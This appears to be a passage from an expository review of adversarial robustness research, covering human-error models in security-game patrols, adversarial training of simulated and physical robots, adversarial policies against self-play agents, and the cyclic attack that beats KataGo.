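Quantal response still assumes that people work out average payoffs correctly before they err. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the average payoff with a simple weighted sum, in a model called *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR):

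w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

They estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from the choices of 33 people. With these weights, raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points deters people as much as cutting its reward by about 2.7 points. If these weights also held in the two-target example, the best patrol would spend 49% of its time at the cash office.

A third approach avoids modelling people. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed an algorithm called MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes mistakes. It plans for a perfect attacker, but requires that if the attacker picks a worse target, the defender's result falls short of the planned one by at most β times the amount the attacker gives up. At β = 0, MATCH has the same worst case as the max-min patrol,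 and when β is large enough it gives the perfect-attacker patrol. β therefore controls how cautious the patrol is, as a single setting does for the restricted Nash response in poker.

With β = 1, MATCH puts the guard at the cash office 56% of the time. An attacker who goes to the control room instead gives up 1.56 points on average, and the defender loses the same amount. This patrol is almost the same as the quantal patrol for λ = 1, although MATCH uses no data on how people choose.

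### The experiments

The experiments share a design based on the Los Angeles airport, which has eight terminals. Three guards protect eight gates or doors. Participants see the rewards and penalties at each gate or door, choose one to attack, and earn money for the points they score. Payoffs range from −10 to 10.

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) studied attackers who have seen little of the patrol. Some participants watched the patrol for 5 or 20 rounds before attacking, some saw nothing, and some learned its exact probabilities. In all, 218 people played 2,960 games. Those in the main experiment were engineering students. They started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents a point, and earned $13.09 on average.

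The COBRA algorithm allows for two human failings. The first is *anchoring*: people who know nothing about a set of options tend to treat them as equally likely, and are slow to change this view as evidence comes in. COBRA therefore assumes that the attacker acts on a mixture of the true probabilities and equal ones. If the mixture is half and half and there are two doors, a guard who is at one door 80% of the time seems to be there 65% of the time. The second failing is that people don't always choose the best option. COBRA assumes that the attacker may pick any door whose payoff seems to be within 2.5 points of the best, and guards against whichever of these choices would hurt the defender most.

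In one of the four sets of payoffs, the perfect-attacker patrol averaged −2.19 against participants who knew the exact probabilities, while a COBRA patrol averaged −0.33. The perfect-attacker patrol did worse even than the max-min patrol, which plans for the worst case and guaranteed at least −1.63. Only 12.5% of participants chose a door that was as good for the defender as the perfect-attacker calculation had assumed. Anchoring mattered most when participants had not observed the patrol, and in that condition the patrols that assumed full anchoring did best with all four sets of payoffs.

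These results probably overstate the usual benefit, because the researchers designed three of the four payoff sets so that small errors by the attacker would hurt the defender. The fourth was zero-sum, so the perfect-attacker and max-min patrols were the same. In one of the three designed sets, the perfect-attacker patrol significantly beat every other patrol against fully informed participants. A different COBRA setting later did slightly better with 40 new participants, −1.35 against −1.50, but the researchers tried it only after seeing the first result.

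Quantal response did better than COBRA in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013), which tested ten patrols on each of seven sets of payoffs. At least 80 online workers played each of the 70 games, and each worker received 50 cents plus one cent for each point. The researchers estimated λ at 0.76 from earlier data and 0.55 from a preliminary experiment. A λ of 0.76 means that attackers are about twice as likely to choose a target worth one point more to them.

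COBRA's weakness was its sharp cutoff. One gate offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10, so COBRA guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of participants attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they succeeded. A quantal model gives every target some chance of attack. It was no better than the perfect-attacker model at predicting the most popular gate, and with either model about two thirds of participants chose a gate other than the predicted one. But its predicted distribution of attacks was much closer to the actual one. The max-min patrol generally had the best worst case, which it is designed to maximize, but it scored lower on average than the quantal patrol in all seven games.

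A strategy based on a poor model of people can do worse than one that doesn't model them. Pita, John and colleagues found that MATCH beat quantal response in an experiment on 100 new payoff sets, in which 363 online workers played 8,823 games in all. They kept MATCH's β at 1 throughout. The quantal model's predictions failed a statistical test of fit on 83 of the 100 payoff sets. When the researchers re-estimated the model's λ separately for 15 of the sets on which MATCH had won, the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH remained significantly better on eight of them, and the other seven showed no clear difference.

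Nguyen and colleagues reversed this result using SUQR, in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. They found that the plain quantal model fitted the choices in 8% of the 100 earlier games, while SUQR fitted them in 51%. They then compared the methods on 22 sets of payoffs, chosen to produce clearly different patrols. The table counts the games with a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Participants | First patrol better | No clear difference | Second patrol better |
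|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal v. perfect-attacker (Yang and colleagues) | Online workers | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Quantal v. max-min (Yang and colleagues) | Online workers | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| MATCH v. quantal (Pita and colleagues, 2012) | Online workers | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| SUQR v. MATCH (Nguyen and colleagues) | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR v. improved MATCH (Nguyen and colleagues) | Online workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |
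| SUQR v. MATCH (Nguyen and colleagues) | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR v. perfect-attacker (Nguyen and colleagues) | Intelligence experts | 19 | 3 | 0 |

The improved MATCH used SUQR's weighted sum to measure the attacker's losses, and a β tuned with the SUQR model. It performed almost as well as SUQR. Most of SUQR's advantage therefore seems to come from modelling more accurately how people judge targets, and a defender can use that model in a cautious method as well as in one that maximises the expected result.

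### Experts, repeated attacks and real patrols

Online workers playing for small sums are not much like terrorists or smugglers, so Nguyen and colleagues recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit as closer stand-ins. These experts chose somewhat better than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfectly. The SUQR patrols used weights estimated from online workers and scored higher on average than the perfect-attacker patrols in all 22 games. Their lead over MATCH was smaller than it had been with online workers, as one would expect if the weights fitted the experts less well.

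The weights also transferred imperfectly to a larger game with 24 targets and nine guards. With the old weights, SUQR was significantly better than MATCH in eight games and worse in three. With weights re-estimated from 388 choices in the larger game, SUQR was better in eleven and worse in one.

Each of these games involved a single attack, but poachers and thieves attack repeatedly. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) reports that in repeated games, people who succeed at one kind of target tend to attack similar targets in the next round, and people who fail tend to avoid them. When researchers fitted SUQR to data from repeated games, the weight on coverage was positive, which implies that guards attract attackers, even though participants were choosing targets with moderate to very low coverage.

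A later model called SHARP deals with this by accounting for how often attacks on each kind of target have succeeded and for how people misjudge probabilities. In the data, people seemed to give too little weight to low and medium probabilities and too much to high ones. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choices, predicts the reverse. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also reports that people's weighting of probabilities contradicts prospect theory. A defender who uses a textbook model of human error without fitting it to attackers' choices could therefore get even the direction of the error wrong.

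In October 2009 the US Federal Air Marshals adopted a Stackelberg system that, like ARMOR, assumed a perfectly rational attacker. The US Coast Guard's PROTECT system, which randomises patrols in Boston harbour, was the first to use quantal response in the field. The PAWS system plans patrols against poachers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park.

The adoption of a patrol method is weak evidence that its assumption about attackers is better than another. Attacks on airports are so rare that a defender could not compare two patrol methods by counting attacks, and would have to fit a model of human error to data from volunteers. De Nittis and Trovò point out that poachers, by contrast, attack often, spend little effort on surveillance and leave plenty of data, so wildlife patrols need such a model most and have the best chance of fitting one.

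### The cost of each wrong assumption

Against simulated attackers who choose imperfectly, a defender did better planning for the wrong λ than for a perfect attacker. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) simulated a defender who hides decoys among the machines of a computer network. They planned decoys for six values of λ and tested each plan against attackers with the same six values, in four versions of the network. The plan that assumed a quantal attacker beat the plan that assumed a perfect one in all 144 cases.

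In the version they analyse most closely, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.49 points on an average of about −77, or less than 1%. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate test that varied the settings of the game. In the main version, the two plans protected almost the same machines in almost the same proportions. The difference came from ties, because the perfect-attacker plan left five machines exactly equally attractive, and its predicted result depended on the attacker picking one that suited the defender. The 75% patrol has the same flaw. When Rahman and colleagues scored the network's vulnerabilities by an older standard, the tied machines differed more in how much the defender lost when they were attacked, and the perfect-attacker plan scored about −80 instead of the predicted −63.

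They also tested one fixed quantal plan, with λ = 2, against 18 attackers, many of whom did not follow the quantal formula. It did better than the perfect-attacker plan against 12 of them, about equally well against two, and worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four who always or often picked the single best target. This is good evidence that a quantal plan doesn't need an exact model of the attacker's errors. But every attacker followed a rule the researchers had written, and the human experiments show that a quantal plan can lose to MATCH when real choices don't fit the formula.

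The two-target example puts both mistakes on the same scale:

- If the defender plans for a perfect attacker and λ is really 1, the average is −1.75 instead of the −1.05 that was possible.
- If the defender plans for λ = 1 and the attacker is perfect, it is −0.72 instead of 0.
- If the defender plans for λ = 0.1 and the attacker is perfect, it is about −1.7 instead of 0.

The first two mistakes each lose the defender about 0.7 points, so the better plan depends mainly on which attacker is more likely. Even the intelligence experts were much closer to λ = 1 than to perfection, so allowing for some human error was reasonable in these experiments. The third mistake is much worse. A defender who assumes that attackers choose almost at random can do worse against a competent attacker than the max-min patrol, which guarantees at least −1.4.

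Attackers' errors can also help a defender learn. A perfect attacker reveals only which target is best, while an imperfect one also reveals how close the other targets are to the best by how often they choose each one. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, proved that a defender can work out a quantal attacker's payoffs from far fewer observations than earlier methods needed with a perfect attacker. The proof assumes that λ is known, but estimates from the human experiments they cite range from 4 to 16, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1.

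## Simulated robots trained against disturbances and opponents

The attackers in the patrol experiments chose targets for their own gain. In robotics, developers have mostly used a simulated adversary to stand in for things that have no aims, such as a slippery floor or a body heavier than the simulator assumed. The adversary pushes the robot when a push will do the most harm, and the developers hope that a robot that keeps its balance under those pushes will also cope with ordinary disturbances. It often does, unless the adversary is so strong that the robot learns nothing. Robots trained to compete against each other turned out to be more fragile, and in 2019 researchers beat some of them with opponents that never stood up.

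### Forces that stand in for friction and weight

Training a robot in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so researchers usually train in a physics simulator. The simulator's masses and friction never quite match the real ones. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed treating every mismatch as an extra force on the robot. For example, friction that is higher than expected acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion.

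Their method, known as RARL, trains two policies. One controls the robot. The other, the adversary, pushes on chosen points of the robot's body and receives the robot's reward with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. Both start from random settings, and training then alternates:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and update the robot's policy for a set number of rounds.
2. Hold the robot's policy fixed and update the adversary for a set number of rounds.
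3. Repeat until the two policies settle.

Pinto and colleagues tested this on five simple simulated machines and chose by hand where the adversary could push each one. For each machine they trained 50 policies from different random starting points. The table gives the average score of the best policy of each kind when nothing disturbed it.

| Machine | Where the adversary pushes | Trained without an adversary | Trained with an adversary |
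|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Centre of the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker (two legs) | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Training under attack had almost no downside in calm conditions, and it helped the half-cheetah and the walker. The researchers then changed the robots' mass and the ground's friction from the values used in training. When friction changed, the ordinary policies' scores fell sharply, while the RARL policies' scores fell less. When both properties changed at once, RARL scored higher at most settings.

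The adversary's attacks made physical sense. When the cart was moving fast with the pendulum upright, the adversary pushed the pendulum in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could have slowed down.

The minimax guarantee does not cover the tests with new masses and friction, because limited forces on a walker's feet cannot reproduce every effect of a heavier torso. The benefit in those tests is an experimental finding and may depend on where the researchers let the adversary push.

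### One adversary or several

A policy trained against a single adversary can learn to counter that adversary's particular behavior instead of becoming more robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the south, the robot learns to lean south and may fall over when the wind stops.

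Suppose the robot's lean x runs from −1 (fully north) to 1 (fully south). The wind w is 1 from the south, −1 from the north and 0 in calm air, and the robot loses (x − w)² points. Trained against a south wind, the robot learns x = 1 and loses nothing, but with that lean it would lose 1 point in calm air and 4 in a north wind. If the adversary switches to a north wind, the robot switches to x = −1, and training can cycle as self-play does in rock-paper-scissors. If the robot instead meets a south wind in half of its *episodes* (attempts at the task) and a north wind in the other half, the best lean is x = 0, which loses 1 point in either wind and none in calm air.

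Adding random noise to a single adversary's pushes helps little, because the noise tends to cancel out over a walk, while a real wind can blow from one side throughout. Vinitsky and colleagues instead trained each robot against a population of adversaries, with one picked at random for each episode. The adversaries differed only in their random starting settings and in the episodes they learned from. Each could add to the robot's motor commands by up to a quarter of the robot's maximum.

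The researchers first paired each finished policy with adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against it and much worse against the others, even though all the adversaries had the same options. Policies trained against three also scored well against adversaries from other runs. The adversaries in groups of three may have been weaker, so a better test is how the policies did on modified robots with no adversary. The next table gives average scores over ten training runs when different parts of the robot's body had unusually high or low friction. The last column is for *domain randomisation*, which randomly varies the simulator's mass and friction during training instead of using an adversary.

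| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population of adversaries made a large difference for the hopper, a modest one for the half-cheetah and almost none for the ant. In an easier set of tests, which changed the mass and friction of the whole robot, the hopper scored 1,182 when trained with no adversary, 1,094 with one and 2,039 with three. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL's better results with one adversary came from its hand-picked points of attack.

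Domain randomisation did best on two robots and worst on the half-cheetah. There, it trained on friction from 0.1 to 0.9 times normal, and the policy learned to do well at the low end by sacrificing performance on the rest of the range. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, it was the most robust method. A developer who can guess the right range may not need an adversary, but a bad guess can make the policy less robust.

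The hopper's score on the harder tests rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then tended to decline. The total amount of practice was the same for every population size, so each adversary in a larger population got less, which may explain the decline.

### Adversaries that are too strong

The adversary's maximum force determines how severe the disturbances are that the robot learns to handle. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. A policy that fails whatever it does can't learn which actions are better.

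Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep and change lanes on an empty road while an adversary could alter its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. They saw three kinds of failure. Some policies became so cautious that they drove poorly. Others never recovered from failures early in training. In the third kind, the adversary always used the largest possible disturbance, and the policy overfitted to it.

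Their remedy was to give the adversary a bonus whenever its disturbance stayed below the maximum, which means the game is no longer zero-sum. Early in training, when almost any disturbance makes the car fail, the adversary earns more by using small ones. As the car improves, small disturbances no longer make it fail, so the adversary has an incentive to use larger ones.

The bonus worked best with a neural-network version of fictitious play. The resulting policy had no collisions under heavy random disturbances or against an adversary trained on the finished policy. When Ma and colleagues changed the car's steering response or the position of its axles, this policy crashed less often than one from ordinary training, with only slightly lower driving performance. Most of the other adversarial methods they tried, including plain RARL, produced policies that crashed more often and drove worse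 than the one from ordinary training.

Another remedy is to train the learner alone before adding the adversary. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a driver in a car-racing simulator and let the adversary take the controls for one step after every ten of the driver's. The driver never earned any reward when the adversary was present from the start, so they first let it practise alone for 550,000 steps.

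The driver is also averse to risk. Its network produces ten separate estimates of how good each action is, and the driver rates an action lower when those estimates disagree. The adversary favours actions on which its own estimates disagree, which leads it towards crashes. The table gives the best average crash penalty per episode that each of the five kinds of driver reached, all using ten estimates. Values closer to zero are better.

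| Training | Tested undisturbed | Tested with random actions | Tested with a trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random actions, risk-averse | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary, risk-averse | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Compared with training against random actions, training against the plain adversary halved the driver's penalty under attack but tripled its penalty in undisturbed driving. With risk aversion added, the adversarially trained driver did best in all three tests.

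A developer can also weaken the adversary by having it make mistakes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) does this with the quantal response model from the patrol experiments. The adversary starts by acting at random, as at λ = 0, and training makes it more rational only as long as the robot's expected score stays above a set threshold. By the end it is almost perfectly rational. Its errors serve only to make learning easier, whereas the quantal patrols were designed for the errors that real attackers were expected to make.

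Reddi and colleagues compared this method with RARL and others on 15 simulated tasks. The baseline was an algorithm that trains without an adversary. In tests with changed properties such as mass and friction, their method scored 49% above the baseline and RARL scored 10% above it. In tests against an adversary trained on the finished policy, their method scored 4% above the baseline and RARL scored 6% below it. Policies trained by gradually raising the adversary's maximum force instead of its rationality did worse than the baseline in both kinds of test.

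A later comparison was less favourable to the rationality schedule. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it and RARL on four tasks against newly trained adversaries and found that they performed about equally well. On a running task for a two-legged walker, the rationality schedule scored 254 and RARL 258, with standard deviations of about 50.

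Wu and colleagues also found that during ordinary adversarial training, the walker spent much of its practice with its body low, barely moving, and so learned little about running. They gave the adversary less reward for attacking a robot that was already unstable. Combined with a change to how the policies estimate future reward, this gave the highest average on all four tasks, though on one of them the average was 190 with a standard deviation of 191 over five training runs. These experiments all indicate that an adversary at full strength from the start can spoil training, but they do not establish which way of restraining it is best.

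### An opponent that never stands up

In all these experiments the adversary had powers that no opponent would have, such as pushing on a robot's foot without touching it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied what an adversary could do using only its own body. They attacked policies that OpenAI researchers had trained by self-play for games between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The other games were a penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling, and they also ran the sumo game with four-legged robots.

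These policies had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, a standard precaution against cycling. Gleave and colleagues froze each policy and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. The adversary could play against the frozen policy as often as needed but had no access to that policy's network.

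In the blocking game, the normal opponent won 47% of episodes and the adversary 86%. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In the penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper did not stand up either. In sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of episodes, fewer than normal opponents did.

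To find out why this worked, the researchers fed the runner a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real one. The runner that could not see its opponent beat the adversary in 99% of episodes, but against it the normal blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner saw, and physical interference played almost no part. Against the adversary, the runner did worse with more information, which would never happen to an ideal reasoner. The results are also non-transitive, even though the game looks like a plain contest of skill.

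Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. An opponent that moved at random and one that stayed still each won less than 1% of episodes in the blocking and sumo games, so a clumsy opponent is unlikely to cause the failure by accident. The attack also worked much less well in sumo between four-legged robots, where the victim observes 15 joint-position values instead of 24.

### Repairing the runner

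The obvious way to repair a beaten policy is *fine-tuning*, which here means training it further against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned one runner against only the adversary, and another against either the adversary or the normal opponent, picked at random for each episode. The mixed training lasted 20 million steps, as long as the adversary's own training (Gleave 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*).

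| Runner | Normal opponent wins | Original adversary wins | New adversary, trained on this runner, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47% | 86% | – |
| Fine-tuned on the adversary only | Far more than before | About 10% | At least as often as the original did |
| Fine-tuned on both | 57% | About 10% | At least as often as the original did |

Both repairs worked against the known adversary. But the runner trained only against that adversary lost its skill against the normal opponent, because the new training didn't reward it. Mixed training prevented most of this loss, but not all.

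Even the mixed repair lowers the runner's overall loss rate only if it faces the adversary in more than about 12 per cent of episodes. If the share of episodes against the adversary is ε and the rest are against the normal blocker, the original runner loses 47 + 39ε per cent of the time and the repaired one loses 57 − 47ε per cent.

Neither repair helped against an attacker who could train again. Adversaries trained against the repaired runners won at least as often as the first adversary had won against the original runner, and they also beat the original. They won differently, by lying down where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning had removed the confusion but left a more ordinary weakness, so repeated rounds of fine-tuning might help. Others later tried repeated rounds in Go.

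The researchers suggested training against a population of opponents as a stronger defence. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this idea in two much simpler games. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid try to hit each other with a beam. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other must infer it from the first player's movements. In both games, the main policy trained against a population of opponents, each trained for as many steps as the main policy.

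In Laser Tag, the self-play policies trained for 25 million steps, and an attacker needed fewer than 15 million on average to outperform them. It needed almost twice as many against policies that had trained with 80 opponents, but attackers that kept training eventually outperformed those too. Training 80 opponents and one main policy takes 81 times as many steps as training the main policy alone, or about 2 billion in all.

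Training against multiple opponents was more efficient in Simple Push. Two opponents protected the victim about as well as 16, and an attacker needed at least as many training steps as the victim to outperform it. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push has only a handful. They also had to make the game easier to attack, because none of their attacks worked on the original version. They added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless signals. A good player would ignore these, but an attacker could learn to confuse the victim with them.

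The defence therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. That can be enough if the developer controls access to the policy and limits how many games an outsider can play against it.

### From the simulator to a physical robot

Much of this work was done only in simulation. The lane-changing car, for instance, was simulated using a model of a real vehicle's dynamics. Adversarial training has since been used on physical robots. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, and mentions earlier work that made four-legged robots better at resisting disturbances.

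Their adversary operates only during training in simulation. It can distort the robot's sensor readings, its map of the ground, its motor commands and the force of its joints, all within fixed limits. In simulation, a policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94% of trials under random disturbances within the same limits, but in none under the learned attack. The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 97% of trials under random disturbances and 96% under the learned attack.

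Zhang and colleagues also found that policies could become timid. An adversary that attacks at every moment changes the robot's experience so much that the policy learns to be cautious all the time. As they made these attacks stronger, the policies lost more performance in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with domain randomisation did. They therefore penalised the adversary for every moment in which it attacked. The adversary learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and to attack when the robot was about to step onto stairs. A moderate penalty improved the robot's policy, but with a very high one the adversary attacked too rarely for the robot to learn much.

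The researchers then compared the two kinds of policy on the physical robot, with 20 trials on each type of ground.

| Ground | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all 100 trials, the adversarially trained policy succeeded 90 times and the other policy 64 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On grass, the gap was only three trials. Many of the other policy's falls happened at thin ridges between two types of ground, and the robot's map was too coarse to show these ridges. The adversary had distorted that map during training, which probably prepared the adversarially trained policy for ground that differed from what the robot sensed.

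These trials test whether the method helps a robot cope with a world that differs from the simulator, which is what Pinto and colleagues designed it to do. A person trying to knock the robot over could target its weaknesses, which stairs and gravel cannot do, so the success rates are weak evidence of how it would fare against a person.

Zhang and colleagues also had the robot copy a 48-second dance. With the policy trained using domain randomisation, small errors built up until the robot lost its balance after 26 seconds. The robot finished the dance when it used the adversarially trained policy.

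## Go programs and the attack that amateurs can see coming

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that wins 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest Go program the public could download at the time, even though the attacker loses to human amateurs. A lack of skill can't explain KataGo's losses, because AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and Go programs have become much stronger since. The simulated runner that fell over in front of an opponent lying on the ground was poor by human standards, so its fragility might just have reflected a lack of skill.

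Go meets two of the three conditions for the minimax guarantee, because it is a two-player zero-sum game and self-play allows every legal move. The attack showed that KataGo did not meet the third, which is that training comes close to equilibrium.

### How KataGo learns

David Wu, a programmer and Go player, released KataGo in 2019. It extends DeepMind's AlphaZero method, and its core is a neural network with two main outputs. For any board position, the *policy output* gives each possible next move a probability, and the *value output* estimates how likely each player is to win.

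The network alone plays about as well as a top-100 European player. To play better, KataGo reads ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*. It steps through promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, gets the network's value for that position, and adds it to a growing tree. Each such addition is a *visit*. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest total of

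average value after the move + α × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of positions already examined from this point, n is the number examined after this move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has examined little. When the search ends, KataGo tends to play the move with the most visits.

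Search can correct the network's mistakes, but only slowly when the network gives the right move a low probability. For an untried move with p = 0.1%, the second term is 0.01α after 100 positions and only 0.1α after 10,000.

KataGo trains in a loop by playing against itself, using search for both sides. The training algorithm adjusts the network so the policy output predicts the moves the search preferred and the value output predicts who won. A better network makes the search stronger, so the next games provide better examples. In the interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published by Go Magic, Wu says KataGo's name comes from *kata*, the sequences of movements that martial artists practise without an opponent.

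*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Both sides of a self-play game use the same network, so they share its errors. If the network wrongly rates some kind of group as safe, the opponent rates it as safe too and is unlikely to attack it. The error then rarely leads to a loss, so training provides few examples that would correct it.

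### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in almost the same way KataGo was trained, except that its opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo, as in the robot experiments. The attacker learned only from its own moves. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. This requires being able to run the network on any position, which anyone with a copy of the program can do, but it does not require access to the network's internal parameters.

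A new attacker network would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against an early version from KataGo's published training history that played without search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, the board is then scored as it stands. The attacker left a few stones scattered through KataGo's territory. A person would regard them as dead, but under these rules they cancel the territory around them. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics chip running for a day), or 0.13% of the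 computation used to train KataGo.

The researchers blocked this trick by preventing KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker from scratch against the patched program, and it found a weakness that has been harder to patch.

### The ring

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A group stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty crossing, called a *liberty*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the opponent removes the whole group.

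In the *cyclic attack*, the attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a large closed ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and begins to fill its liberties. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and cannot defend itself. Instead, it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the entire ring and wins the game.

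For most of such a game, KataGo's value output puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. A person who knows the trick can see the capture coming much earlier, and Tseng and colleagues judge that even an amateur could almost always defend against the attack.

The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing patch. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

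| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but it is not a practical defence because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Searching beyond 600 visits did not help the attacker and may have hurt it.

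Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

The attacker is a bad Go player. Novices beat it when the researchers put it on an online Go server for a month. The results are therefore non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Other researchers had argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, which would have made such a cycle unlikely at KataGo's level.

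### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against programs this strong. ELF OpenGo, for example, had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The attacker was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still simulated KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

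People transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned it by studying the attacker's games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes Pelrine as an amateur. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several leading programs, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt.

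As with the poker programs, ordinary play had not exposed the weakness. Many professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for about three years, and nobody is known to have exploited the ring in that time. But once a computer search had found it, a person could use it without access to the program, even against programs that had not been part of the search. A developer who keeps a policy private is therefore still exposed if an attacker can practise on a similar public one.

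### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This method is called *positional adversarial training*. As online players found new kinds of ring, Wu added positions containing them, and the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

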